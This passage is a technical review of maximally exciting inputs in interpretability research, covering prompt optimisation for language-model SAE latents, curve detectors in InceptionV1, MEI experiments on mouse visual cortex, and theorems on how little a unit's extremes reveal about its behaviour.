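*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) assembled 205 latents from SAEs for two language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The latents differ in how often they respond, how many different tokens they respond to, and whether the response falls on one token or spreads over a passage. A prompt's score is the latent's activation on it divided by the highest activation among the latent's top natural examples. Only prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9 count, because lower values often mean repeated words and higher ones mean gibberish. On a sample of prompts, cross-entropy had a correlation of 0.94 with people's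 ratings of fluency.

The benchmark includes two extensions of EPO. EPO changes one token at a time, so it can get stuck when an improvement needs two changes at once. EPO-Assist asks GPT-4o for variations on the current prompts every 50 rounds. EPO-Inpainting freezes the tokens that contribute most, plus a random selection of others, and has a second language model rewrite the rest. The group also asked GPT-4o to write prompts by itself from the top natural examples and an automatic description of the latent. The results for the 102 Gemma latents were:

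| Method | Beat the top natural examples | Beat EPO |
|---|---|---|
| EPO | about 95% of latents | – |
| EPO-Assist | 95% | 57% |
| EPO-Inpainting | 97% | 60% |
| GCG | 69% | 6% |
| GPT-4o alone | 17% | 3% |

The upper limit of 9 is generous enough that the "UCLA work" prompt would barely pass if both models scored text alike, so prompts can beat natural text under this limit without sounding natural. The individual cases are more informative. For one latent, the automatic description misled GPT-4o, while the optimised prompts showed that the latent responds mostly to the number "1". For another, the top natural examples suggested that the latent responds to recent celebrities, but prompts about famous people from the past activated it more strongly.

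A second task shows that a search can reach its target through a shortcut. Each item is a short story with one sentence that the method may rewrite, and the aim is to make the model predict a different last word. In a story about a politician's healthcare plan, the search had to change the prediction from "sound" to "rash". EPO put "shingles" into the sentence, which makes "rash" more likely, but in the sense of a skin condition. In eight of 20 sampled stories, EPO inserted the target word itself. Such shortcuts can be useful when the target is a latent, because they can reveal that it responds to a word's form and not its meaning. GPT-4o, which was told the target word, beat EPO in 88% of the stories.

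Fluency may matter less for interpretation than the design of these methods implies. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) had three raters, one of them an author, score prompts for 60 Gemma latents from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the natural examples). For plain GCG, which has no fluency penalty, ratings rose with activation (r = 0.645). Adding a penalty did not noticeably improve the ratings, and stronger penalties lowered the activations. However, the raters saw an explanation of each latent and its top natural examples before scoring, so their ratings measure whether they could recognise a known pattern in a prompt, which is easier than discovering the pattern from the prompt alone.

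Cardoso and colleagues also checked how well the gradient predicts which swaps will help. Among the 1,024 tokens with the best gradient scores, helpful swaps were spread almost evenly through the ranking, but the largest gains were concentrated near the top. Chance also affected the results, with runs from the same starting prompt typically differing by 20% of the best natural activation. A starting prompt written by the model beat a random one in 62% of cases.

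Their own method, ADAPT, starts by building prompts from tokens to which the model assigns high probability. It then mixes gradient-guided swaps with swaps drawn from the model's predictions, and keeps three separate groups of prompts so that one early success does not dominate the search. Across 486 latents, it reached a higher activation than GCG on 70% and than EPO on 79%. The comparison somewhat disadvantages EPO, which also optimises for fluency, while the score counts only activation. ADAPT can also target two latents at once. For one that responds to Marvel films and one that responds to magnets, it produced a prompt containing "Stark magnet" (Tony Stark is a Marvel character).

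Even a perfect search for exciting inputs would reveal little about some latents. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) examined 100 latents in every layer of two Gemma models. In later layers, the latents matched the tokens they make the model more likely to produce, and no longer the tokens that activate them. An exciting input shows only what activates such a latent, so researchers also need to look at the latent's effect on the output.

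Other researchers have used similar searches for other purposes. *Automated Feature Labeling with Token-Space Gradient Descent* (2025) optimises a latent's verbal label instead of its input, and *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* (2026) looks for fluent prompts that make a model less sycophantic.

### Latents and concept vectors in image models

In images, researchers can compare the MEI of an SAE latent directly with the MEI of a neuron or channel from the same layer. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (Szokalski and Modrzejewski, 2026) did this for one layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which generates pictures by removing noise in steps. One channel's MEIs mixed eyes, noses, paws and feathers, and its top natural examples were cats, dogs and bears. The MEIs were unclear even though the search had worked, raising the channel's activation to 14.3,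 compared with 3 to 5 in normal use. Many SAE latents gave clearer MEIs, including human figures and roses, and these matched their natural examples.

The most useful case was a latent whose top natural examples had no object or texture in common. Its MEIs consistently showed strokes running from the top left to the bottom right, and the natural examples turned out to share that diagonal composition. The starting images could have biased the searches, because the model had generated each one with the same latent artificially amplified. Every run the two researchers tested without such a start ended in noise. For the diagonal latent, the amplified images showed no consistent diagonal, so the starting image probably did not supply the pattern. The evidence is otherwise thin, because the researchers judged the pictures by eye and tuned the regularisers separately for channels and latents.

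Changing the network is a stronger check, but it tests which decisions depend on a latent, not what excites it. *SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) trained an SAE on the last layer before the classifier in ResNet-18, an image network, using a dataset of ten classes. The MEI of a "golf ball" latent developed from noise into circles and then into dimpled balls, and a heat map for a photograph placed the latent's response on the ball. This agreement is encouraging but not surprising so close to the output of a ten-class network. Another latent responded to towers, and its top natural examples included both churches and old, column-shaped petrol pumps. When Flovik reduced this latent's influence on the classifier, accuracy fell for petrol pumps but hardly changed for churches. What excites a latent is therefore a poor guide to which decisions depend on it.

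A concept vector may not represent the concept it is named after. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) tested this in ResNet50 by computing MEIs for concept vectors. The MEI for a "car" vector contained road and vegetation as well as car parts, and the vector's top natural examples were wide scenes with roads and buildings.

To test how well a probe could do from surroundings alone, the group collected pictures without cars that the first probe had classified as containing them. They then trained a second probe to pick out those mistakes, without showing it any cars. Across 148 concepts, probes trained this way detected the real concept with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. When the group removed the second probe's direction from the "car" vector, roads and vegetation became much less prominent in the MEI.

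Here the MEIs, the natural examples and the accuracy test all pointed to the same fault. Another fault was hard to see in either the MEIs or the top natural examples. Heat maps showed that vectors for "building" often relied on the upper corners of a picture, perhaps as a sign of sky.

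## The view that the input shows what the unit detects

The MEI of the "car" vector contained roads and vegetation, and other tests confirmed that the vector responded to a car's surroundings. Many researchers expect MEIs to agree with other tests in this way because they think an MEI shows what a unit detects and leaves out whatever merely tends to appear alongside it in photographs.

### The argument from causation

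*Feature Visualization* argues that optimisation separates the causes of a unit's response from what merely accompanies them, and a small example shows how it can. Suppose a unit with inputs x₁ and x₂ computes f(x) = x₁. The two inputs are always equal in the dataset, which consists of (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The top natural example is (2, 2), and we can't tell from the dataset that only x₁ matters. The gradient, however, is (1, 0) everywhere. If the input's length can be at most 1, a search that follows the gradient from (0, 0) ends at (1, 0) and never changes x₂. If x₁ stands for a bird and x₂ for the branch it sits on, the search produces a bird without a branch.

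Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, conclude that an MEI establishes a causal link, because the search added everything in the picture to make the unit respond more. This holds for plain gradient ascent, but regularisers also shape the picture. A generator trained on photographs of birds on branches may draw a branch with every bird. *Feature Visualization* describes this as a trade-off. Stronger regularisers make the images more realistic and more closely connected to the inputs the network receives in use, but they may let in misleading correlations that weak regularisers keep out. The causal argument is therefore strongest for the least natural-looking pictures.

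Even then, it shows only that the pattern in the MEI is enough to excite the unit, and other patterns may excite it too. One unit's MEI had eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. When the researchers set the search to produce several images that differed from one another, some had no eyes and one had edges that curved upwards. They concluded that the unit responds mostly to the texture of fur. The natural images that most excited the unit broadly supported this, and included a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur. The article warns that "by itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding", and recommends combining it with other tools.

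### Ten curve detectors

The most thorough attempt to follow that advice is *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020), which studies ten units in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. The group expected to need a week to understand these units but spent months on them. They chose curves because artificial curves are easy to draw, and because the units are only a few layers from the pixels, so the group could trace every connection back to the image.

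The MEI of each unit shows a curve, and the orientation differs from unit to unit. The search still produced curves when the researchers added a term that rewards variety, which they took as evidence that curves cause the response. They also wanted to show that the units respond to curves of many kinds, that they respond to little else, and that together they cover every orientation. An MEI is much weaker evidence for these three claims.

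An MEI shows only the extreme of a unit's behaviour, and the unit might do something quite different at ordinary levels. To check this, the group sampled photographs across the whole range of responses of one unit, number 379. The photographs that excited it most contained curves like the one in its MEI. Those that excited it weakly contained curves that were too flat, slightly misaligned or otherwise imperfect. Responses near zero came mostly from straight lines or images with no arcs. The most negative responses, measured before the nonlinearity, came from curves turned more than 45 degrees away from the one in the MEI.

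Nick Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the unit's responses, so that they could not bias his search for curves. The strength of the response cleanly separated his labels. However, the unit fires in only 11% of cases, usually weakly, and Cammarata had noticed no curve in many of the images that excited it. When the group weighted each level of response by its size and frequency, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total. The group attributed the rest to labelling errors and to misfires on noisy images.

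They had some evidence for this explanation. Multiplying each activation in the previous layer by its weight gives its exact contribution to the unit's value before the nonlinearity. The group turned these contributions into pictures, which revealed faint curves in many of the images where Cammarata had seen none. Clocks were common among the unit's top photographs, and the pictures showed that the unit was responding to the curves in them. But the group made the pictures with the same optimisation technique that produces MEIs, so this check is less independent than the hand labelling.

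Drawn curves provide a test that needs no photographs or gradients. The group rendered curves with a range of orientations and radii, and the best ones raised the response as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. These curves were similar in orientation and curvature to the one in the unit's MEI, and changing their colour and lighting made little difference. To test whether any shape with the right orientation would excite the unit, the group also drew angles made of two straight lines. Angles excited the unit less than curves did, and the response rose as the corner became rounder. One weakness was that barely visible changes to a curve could shift the response by several standard deviations.

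To test whether the ten units detect rotated versions of the same thing, the group rotated photographs that excited one of them. As that unit's response faded, the response of the unit with the next orientation rose. Some orientations had gaps between them, partly filled by "double curve" units that respond to two very different orientations. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, later trained sparse autoencoders on the same layer. Some latents matched the known curve detectors, and others responded to curves at the missing orientations. One double-curve unit split mainly into two ordinary curve latents and one double-curve latent, which responded more weakly as Gorton increased the sparsity penalty. Studying units one at a time had therefore described the ten curve detectors accurately but missed others that the layer represents across several units.

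All of these tests depend on the inputs researchers choose, but the weights can be read without any input. Olah and colleagues examined the five-by-five grid of weights connecting a simpler curve detector, one layer earlier, to one of the ten units. When both respond most strongly to the same orientation, the positive weights form a curve, so the unit adds up evidence for short pieces along the curve. When their orientations are opposite, the weights along that path are negative. The next layer uses the ten units to build detectors for circles, spirals and other curved shapes. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, then built a network with hand-set weights, using the same design. Its units responded to drawn curves much as the originals do, but were less reliable when colour and texture changed.

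All these results would be hard to explain if the units did not detect curves. Olah and colleagues still allow that the units may also respond to some other stimulus that is rare or excites them only weakly, and they do not know what many of the smaller weights do.

The MEIs also contained short lines sticking out at right angles from the curve, a detail not covered by the word "curve". The units do respond slightly more when such lines are present. Cammarata and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including wheel spokes, the markings on clock faces, fur, and a side effect of how the network builds the units, but favour none of them.

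Curve detectors are an easy case, since most people would expect a vision network to contain them. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes a less obvious family of units in InceptionV1 that respond to fine detail on one side of their receptive field and smooth areas on the other. Nobody on the project had predicted these units, but they make sense as a way to find the edge of an object against a blurred background. Olah and colleagues report that every test they used on curve detectors also works on this family, with some adjustment. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) applies the drawn-curve test to features in vision transformers, a different kind of network.

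A plausible reading of an MEI can be wrong for units deeper in the network. One unit in the layer after the ten curve detectors seemed to detect upward-facing curves, but it also responded at two other angles for no clear reason. Photographs showed that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant. Cammarata and colleagues still think that an MEI and a set of photographs are usually enough to identify a unit's main function, and say they understood the basics of the curve detectors at first glance. Researchers who study a whole network have to rely on this shortcut because they cannot spend months on every group of ten units.

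### MEIs as test images

If an MEI shows what a unit detects, researchers can use it as a stimulus in further experiments. *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (Longon, 2025) uses MEIs this way to study how the image classifier ResNet18 recognises objects at different sizes. ResNet18 processes images in blocks, and each block adds its input to its output, channel by channel. Longon suspected that in some channels the input responds to a small version of a feature and the output to a larger version, so that their sum responds to both.

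To look for such channels, Longon computed one MEI for the channel at the block's input and another for the processed signal just before the addition. A channel had to pass two tests:

1. Enlarging the input's MEI to twice its size had to raise the response of the processed signal.
2. After the addition, the response to the input's MEI had to be between two thirds and one and a half times the response to the other MEI.

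In each of two intermediate blocks, about 18% of channels passed (23 in one and 46 in the other). Some pairs of MEIs clearly showed the same thing at two sizes, such as a cylinder or a spotted texture. The top photographs fitted this pattern. In the channels Longon displayed, the input and the processed signal shared no top photographs, while the sum's top photographs often included some from each.

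Longon then disabled the channels that had passed, replacing their activations with their averages, and measured how well the network classified enlarged photographs. Disabling these channels reduced accuracy more than disabling the same number of other channels, even after accounting for the difference between the two groups on photographs at normal size. The effect was small but appeared at all five degrees of enlargement. This gives some independent support for a link between the channels and recognition at different sizes. The selection of channels is less secure, because it relied entirely on responses to MEIs, and a channel that responds similarly to two artificial images may not respond similarly to photographs.

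### The inception loop in mouse visual cortex

Researchers cannot read a living cell's weights, but they can show the animal the cell's MEI. Walker and Sinz did this for neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) of five awake mice. On the first day, each mouse saw 5,000 different natural images for half a second each, and another 100 images ten times each. Meanwhile, a microscope recorded more than 2,000 neurons through a fluorescent marker that brightens when a cell is active.

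Overnight, the group trained a convolutional network to predict the responses. The network also accounted for where the mouse was looking, how wide its pupils were and whether it was running, since all three affect the recordings. Averaged over all neurons, its predictions reached 77.8% of the accuracy that the noise in the recordings allowed. The group then chose 150 neurons per mouse, computed an MEI for each, and over the following days showed each image 20 times to the same neurons. They found the cells again using three-dimensional scans of the tissue, and confirmed the matches by comparing responses to repeated images.

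The MEIs contained sharp corners, checkerboards, curved strokes and irregular dotted textures. Textbooks usually describe a V1 neuron's preferred stimulus as a Gabor patch, a set of parallel stripes that fades out towards the edges, much like the oriented lines that Hubel and Wiesel found to excite neurons in cats. The usual model of a complex cell adds the squared outputs of two Gabor filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart, and its best stimulus is also a Gabor patch.

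The group also fitted a linear version of the model to the same recordings, and many of its receptive fields looked like Gabor patches. A physiologist who used only the linear method could therefore have concluded that the textbook account was right. Walker and Sinz speculate that a small animal such as a mouse may benefit from extracting complex features early, because it has less brain tissue for later processing.

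The unfamiliar details could have been artefacts of the network, so the group compared each neuron's response to its MEI with its response to four other images:

| Comparison image | Stronger average response to the MEI | Significantly stronger to the MEI | Significantly stronger to the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear receptive field | 569 of 750 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor patch | 131 of 150 | 93 | 2 |
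| Best natural image, masked to the MEI's size and position | 114 of 150 | 52 | 11 |
| The same natural image, unmasked | 102 of 150 | 62 | 11 |

The comparison with Gabor patches tests the textbook view most directly, and its result was the clearest. The comparisons with natural images were closer. If no neuron had a real preference, chance would produce about four significant results in each direction among 150 neurons. Eleven neurons significantly preferred the masked natural image, so in a few cases the MEI was probably not the best image for the real cell, even though the alternatives came from only 5,000 photographs screened with the model.

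An image could also score well because it excites all neurons. To rule this out, the group showed every selected neuron the MEIs of the others, and the neurons consistently responded more to their own. The correlation between predicted and measured responses across the MEIs shown to a neuron averaged 0.68.

An MEI is also a poor template for predicting how a neuron will respond to other images, because the high response it produces depends on the neuron's nonlinear behaviour. The group used each MEI as a linear filter, scoring 100 natural images by how closely they matched it pixel by pixel, and compared the scores with the neuron's responses. The linear receptive fields predicted the responses better than the MEIs did, although they excited the neurons less when shown as images.

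The biggest limit on the result is the choice of neurons. The group kept cells in the top half for reliability and in the top 30% for how well both the network and the linear model predicted them. After removing cells that were too close together, they had 206 to 346 candidates per mouse, and took the 150 for which the network had the largest advantage over the linear model. This last step favours strongly nonlinear cells, whose MEIs are likely to differ from their linear receptive fields, so the figure of 569 out of 750 is not an estimate for V1 as a whole.

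The requirement that the linear model also predict a cell well has the opposite effect, because it probably excluded many complex cells, which have no single best image. The search reached the same MEI from different starting points. Walker and Sinz interpret this as a sign that the selected cells have few obvious invariances, which may be partly due to how the cells were selected.

A smaller limit is that the comparisons with Gabor patches and natural images come from a single mouse. The "best" Gabor patch and natural image for each cell were also chosen using the model, so the real cell might have responded more strongly to one that the model ranked lower. The unmasked photograph was simply the full version of the best masked one, and another full photograph in the collection might have excited the cell more. These limits don't undermine the main finding that a network trained only on responses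 to photographs could be used to design unfamiliar images that excited many real neurons more than the standard stimuli did. The experiment also tested the causal argument outside the network, by recording how living cells responded to images made with the model's gradient.

### Reconstructing images from MEIs

If MEIs describe what neurons detect, they should also help reconstruct what an animal is seeing from its neurons' activity. The simplest method adds together the MEIs of all the recorded neurons, giving more weight to neurons that responded strongly, to produce a rough picture of the image. *MEIcoder* (Sobotka, Baroni and Antolík, 2025) builds a more flexible method on this idea. For each neuron, a small network turns the response into a map the size of the image, and the program multiplies this map by the neuron's MEI, pixel by pixel. A convolutional network then combines the results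 into a reconstruction.

They tested it on recordings of 8,587 neurons from the visual cortex of one mouse, with 4,500 images for training. They scored the reconstructions by structural similarity, on which an exact copy scores 1. Their method scored 0.400, and the best of five existing methods scored 0.321. They also removed three components of the method one at a time, on this and two other datasets, and removing the MEIs worsened the reconstructions most.

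This adds to the mouse experiment because Sobotka and colleagues used MEIs for every neuron in the recording, not just those a model predicted well. When they trained the method separately on the 3,000 most nonlinear neurons and the 3,000 least nonlinear, the scores were almost the same (0.321 and 0.324).

The evidence for the finer details of MEIs is weaker. Replacing the MEIs with linear receptive fields lowered the score only from 0.400 to 0.364, so much of the benefit may come from information that both contain, such as where in the image each neuron responds. Adding moderate random noise (standard deviation 0.5, with pixel values between −1 and 1) lowered the score only to 0.390.

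The MEIs come from an encoding model fitted to the same recordings, so they give the decoder no new data. They mainly help by giving it a summary of each neuron that would be hard to learn from a few thousand images. On a simulated cat cortex with 45,000 training images and 46,875 neurons, the advantage almost disappeared. MEIcoder scored 0.774, and a method that searches for an image to match the recorded responses scored 0.771.

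## The view that the input shows behaviour natural inputs do not call on

The work on curve detectors and mouse neurons is good evidence that an MEI can show a feature that also excites the unit in photographs, but the network may still process the MEI quite differently. A search for the highest response will use any route through the network that increases the unit's response, including combinations of activations that no photograph produces. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) argue that this happens in ordinary trained networks and that MEIs therefore do not explain how a network processes natural images. They support this with an experiment on a standard image classifier and theorems about how much one can learn about a function from its extremes.

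### The path-similarity test

Photographs of cats share features such as paws, so if a network has units for those features, every cat photograph should activate some of the same units. If the MEI for the "cat" output shows what makes the network recognise cats, it should activate those units too. Geirhos and colleagues tested this in InceptionV1, the network that contains the curve detectors.

For each pair of images, they took the two lists of activations in a layer and computed Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 if both lists put the activations in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. They averaged this over pairs of photographs from the same class (s_same), pairs from different classes (s_diff), and pairs made up of a photograph and an MEI for its class (s_MEI). They then rescaled the result for each layer:

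score = (s_MEI − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff).

Suppose s_same is 0.40, s_diff is 0.20 and s_MEI is 0.25. The score is then 0.05 / 0.20, or 0.25. A score of 1 means that the MEI resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble one another. A score of 0 means, for example, that a cat MEI resembles photographs of cats only as much as photographs of pizzas do.

They chose units in the last layer because each one stands for a known class. Nobody knows in advance which photographs should excite a unit in the middle of the network, and researchers usually compute an MEI to find out.

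InceptionV1 has 138 layers and sublayers, and the group estimated that comparing every pair of photographs would take about 1,800 years, so they compared only a sample of pairs. They picked ten classes at random and computed ten MEIs for each with the method from *Feature Visualization*. They left out photographs that the network had misclassified.

The score stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose in the last third. The group got the same overall result with two other measures of similarity. They do not object to an MEI differing from photographs in the earliest layers, which respond to simple features such as edges. The low scores in the middle layers are a more serious problem, because units there respond to textures and parts of objects, which an MEI for a class should share with photographs of it. The rise near the end is weaker evidence than it may seem that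 the network processes MEIs and photographs in the same way, because the search raises the class's output directly and so has to change the layers just before that output in a way that favours the class.

A reviewer asked whether MEIs score low simply because they are out of distribution. Geirhos and colleagues recalculated s_same and s_diff with two other sets of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as the original dataset but differs enough to lower standard models' accuracy by 10 to 15 percentage points. NINCO contains only objects from outside those classes. If an ordinary change of dataset explained the low scores, same-class similarity should have dropped towards the level of the MEIs. It stayed well above that level in all but the last few layers. They conclude that either the shift does not matter or MEIs are much further from the training images than NINCO is. The second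 explanation seems more likely, since both new datasets still consist of photographs.

### What a score can and cannot reveal

An MEI with a high score could still be a poor explanation. Geirhos and colleagues imagine a dataset in which every cow stands on grass, and a unit that responds only to the grass. An MEI showing a realistic cow on grass would score highly but mislead the viewer about what the unit detects.

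The same example shows why a low score can overstate the problem. If a unit responds only to cows, a good MEI might leave out the grass. Photographs of cows resemble one another partly because of the grass, so this MEI would score lower for omitting something irrelevant to the unit. Supporters of the first view count that omission as an advantage of MEIs. The omission could explain a moderately low score, but probably not scores near 0 across most of the network, because an MEI of a cow should still share the cow's features with the photographs.

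Two inputs can also produce similar activations even if the network's responses to them depend on different units. The test compares all the activations in a layer, including many that may have little effect on the output. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025), a study of methods that mark the important parts of an image, uses similar layer-by-layer comparisons but treats them only as a measure of geometric similarity. It uses a separate intervention to establish what an output depends on. An analogous experiment for MEIs would disable the units that the response to photographs of a class depends on and measure how far the response to the MEI falls.

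Testing last-layer units also limits the conclusion. The network can process an MEI for a class differently from natural inputs at any layer. A curve detector is only a few layers from the pixels, so a search has fewer ways to activate it through unusual processing. The test therefore provides little evidence about units such as curve detectors, for which the first view is best supported.

### Making images that pass

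Geirhos and colleagues ran the path-similarity test on only one network and one way of making MEIs, so another method might do better. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) applies the test to images made by starting from a photograph instead of noise. If x₀ is the photograph and a(x) is the list of activations that image x produces in a chosen layer, the search maximises

f(x) − λ‖a(x) − a(x₀)‖.

The first term strengthens the target feature, and the penalty keeps the network's processing of the image close to its processing of the photograph. The search applies the same random crops to both images. Penalising differences in an early layer worked best. Penalising pixel differences allowed only faint changes, and penalising differences in a late layer produced distortions across the picture.

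Conventional MEIs again did badly on the test, but the new images passed. On average, their activations correlated more strongly with those of natural images from the class than the natural images' activations did with one another. The paper calls the results "supernatural", but they may have a simple explanation. Suppose that each photograph's activations are the sum of a pattern shared by the whole class and an equally strong, unrelated pattern unique to that photograph. The activations for two photographs then have a correlation of 0.5, while the shared pattern has a correlation of about 0.71 with the activations for each. An image that exaggerates what the class has in common can therefore score above 1.

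The result shows that a search can raise a unit's response without leaving the range of activations that photographs produce. It is weaker evidence that the images explain the unit, because the search starts from a photograph, which would pass the test unchanged, and the penalty favours staying close to it. The results also depend on λ, the strength of the penalty. The images drifted towards conventional MEIs without a penalty, while a very strong one gave excellent similarity in early layers but reduced it in later ones.

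*Feature Accentuation* also shows how a natural-looking image could mislead. Starting from a photograph of an iguana, the search can strengthen the output for "school bus", one of the classes that the photograph inhibits most. The picture changes a great deal, and a viewer might conclude that the network had detected something like a bus in the iguana. To prevent this, the paper recommends showing the changes only where a separate method finds that the original photograph excited the target. It also warns that realistic images do not guarantee good explanations, and that keeping an image natural may hide the feature a researcher needs to find, such as a misleading cue in the background.

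Other researchers have dropped maximisation altogether. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025), for example, builds an image by matching its activations to those of natural images.

### Strong responses to nearly blank pictures

InceptionV1 dates from 2014, but more recent evidence from a different kind of experiment suggests that its unusual routes are not just a weakness of old networks. *SPOOK* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) studied two current encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use. OpenCLIP learned to match pictures with captions, and DINOv3 learned from pictures alone.

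The group chose a target direction in the encoder's output, such as the one for the caption "a photo of an Irish water spaniel". They started with a white picture and tried 50,000 random changes to single colour values, keeping a change only if it brought the output closer to the target direction, as measured by the cosine of the angle between them. The resulting pictures looked like white canvases with a few coloured dots.

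For OpenCLIP, the search changed an average of 0.29% of each picture's values, or about 440 out of 150,528, but 94% of the pictures were closer to their own target than to any of the other 999 classes. Their average similarity to the target was 0.33, compared with 0.27 for real photographs of the class. For DINOv3, 86% of the pictures matched their own target best, with an average similarity of 0.54, compared with 0.58 for photographs. Random dots did not have this effect, and pictures made for one encoder worked poorly on the other, so the search relied on something specific to each network.

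Gupta and colleagues gradually blended each dotted picture into a photograph of its target. Similarity often fell sharply partway through and recovered only near the photograph. We would expect it to stay high throughout if the dots were a faint version of what the photograph contains. The drop suggests that the two pictures match the target in different ways, but this is only modest evidence because a blend of two photographs can also be hard to recognise.

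These pictures are not typical MEIs, because the search had no regulariser to favour recognisable shapes. They show that a modern network can respond strongly to an image with no recognisable content. Only a test such as path similarity can show whether regularised MEIs rely on similar effects.

Two other studies distinguish the highest response a search can produce from a unit's ordinary activity. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026), an optimised picture raised an encoding model's predicted response in a face-selective area of the human brain about four times as much as a portrait photograph did. The paper adds that the model was not treating the picture as a face "in any everyday sense". Szokalski and Modrzejewski found that one latent in their image generator gave its strongest MEI at a different stage of generation from the one where it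 was most active in ordinary use, so a researcher who studied only that MEI would have missed the stage of peak ordinary activity.

### What a function's extremes leave open

All of these experiments concern particular networks and methods, but the theorems in *Don't trust your eyes* apply to any method that describes a unit by its extremes. The theorems assume that the researcher knows exactly which inputs give the unit's highest and lowest responses, and what those responses are.

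Even with both the MEI and the least exciting input, a researcher may learn very little about how a unit responds to the inputs in between. Consider two units with a single input x between 0 and 1, one computing x and the other x²⁰. Both have their minimum of 0 at x = 0 and their maximum of 1 at x = 1, so a researcher could not tell them apart by their MEIs and least exciting inputs. At x = 0.9, however, the first responds with 0.9 and the second with only 0.12. The first responds to a wide range of inputs, while the second stays below half its maximum until x reaches about 0.97.

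Someone who knows only the extremes can guess that the response to any other input is halfway between the highest and lowest responses, and this guess will never be wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for many kinds of function, no other rule can guarantee a smaller error.

The proof uses a pair of functions much like x and x²⁰. One stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then climbs in a straight line to 1. The other climbs to 1 by x = 0.5 and stays there. Both have a minimum at x = 0 and a maximum at x = 1, but at x = 0.5 the first is 0 and the second is 1, so any guess at the value there must be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. Each function has a flat stretch where it stays at an extreme, but the argument does not depend on this, because x²⁰ and the twentieth root of x have no flat stretches and still differ widely at x = 0.5, where they are about 0.000001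 and 0.97.

The group also considered an easier task, which is to say only whether the response to a new input is nearer the maximum or the minimum. Their results for both tasks are:

| What the researcher knows about the function | Can the extremes reliably predict the response, even approximately? | Can they reliably tell whether it is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
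| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a neural network that fits some set of data as well as possible | No | No |
| Its slope never exceeds a known limit | No | Only if the limit is low enough |
| It consists of linear pieces | No | No |
| It only rises or only falls | No | No |
| It is convex (it never bends downwards) | No | No |
| It is linear, with several inputs | No | No |
| It is linear, with one input | Yes | Yes |
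| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

"Linear" here allows for an added constant. "No" means that every prediction rule can fail. With rare exceptions, for any function in the row there is another with the same extremes, and any rule will be wrong about at least one of the two by at least half the range, or at least a quarter for convex functions.

The answer for linear functions with several inputs may be surprising, because the MEI of a linear unit can be a copy of its weights. It depends on the constraint. Suppose that two inputs must each lie between 0 and 1, and compare

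f(x) = 0.9x₁ − 0.1x₂ + 0.1 and g(x) = 0.1x₁ − 0.9x₂ + 0.9.

Both f and g reach their maximum of 1 at (1, 0) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 1), but at (1, 1), f gives 0.9 and g gives 0.1. The search pushes each input to its limit, so the MEI shows only the sign of each weight, not its size.

Limiting the input's length to 1 removes the problem. The unit 3x₁ + 4x₂ then has the MEI (0.6, 0.8) and a maximum response of 5. Multiplying the MEI by 5 gives the unit's weights, which determine its response to every input. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that a linear function's MEI can reveal its weights when the inputs are not confined to a box, and that regularisation might help similarly. The choice of constraint can therefore determine whether an MEI is informative, at least for very simple units.

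### Do the theorems apply to real networks?

The theorems concern the worst case. They prove that a misleading unit with the same extremes could exist, but not that training often produces one. This is true even of the row about networks that fit their data, because the proof starts with the two functions and then invents data that each fits perfectly. A classifier trained on photographs has to fit those photographs, which rules out many functions that the proof allows.

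Geirhos and colleagues reply that their counterexamples are very simple functions, not contrived ones that ordinary training could never find. They leave open how often training on realistic data leads to such functions, and think answering this would require solving major problems in learning theory. For an individual unit, an experiment can answer the question without a general theory. Photographs from across curve detector 379's whole range of responses showed that the MEI was a reasonable guide to the unit, which the MEI alone could not have shown.

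Another objection is that the theorems use too strict a definition of "understand". The definition requires predictions for every possible input, and almost every possible combination of pixel values is noise. A researcher who says that a unit detects curves is not claiming to know how it responds to noise. The definition also limits a rule's largest error, so a rule that worked on nearly every photograph could still fail.

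This objection has some force, but less than it first appears. Predicting only whether a response is nearer the maximum or the minimum is a modest goal, and MEIs mostly do not make even that possible. The failure is also not always limited to one odd input. On the interval from 0 to 1, x and x²⁰ both peak at 1, yet they differ by about 0.45 on average. Geirhos and colleagues accept that their definition will not match everyone's idea of understanding, but they chose it because earlier papers had claimed that MEIs would reveal what a network detects.

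People also use knowledge that the theorems leave out when they interpret an MEI, such as what objects look like and what neighbouring units do. This knowledge may help them guess correctly, and the theorems are compatible with experiments in which people predicted responses better than chance. The theorems imply only that a guess that is correct for one unit may be wrong for another with the same extremes.

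The theory also suggests that units closer to linear should be easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of InceptionV1. Starting from photographs that strongly excited each unit, they measured how much the gradient changed direction during a search. Units whose gradient turned less in the first few steps tended to be easier for people to interpret (a rank correlation of −0.36 between the angle and the interpretability score). The distance from a straight path over the whole search had no significant relation to interpretability. They call the evidence preliminary.

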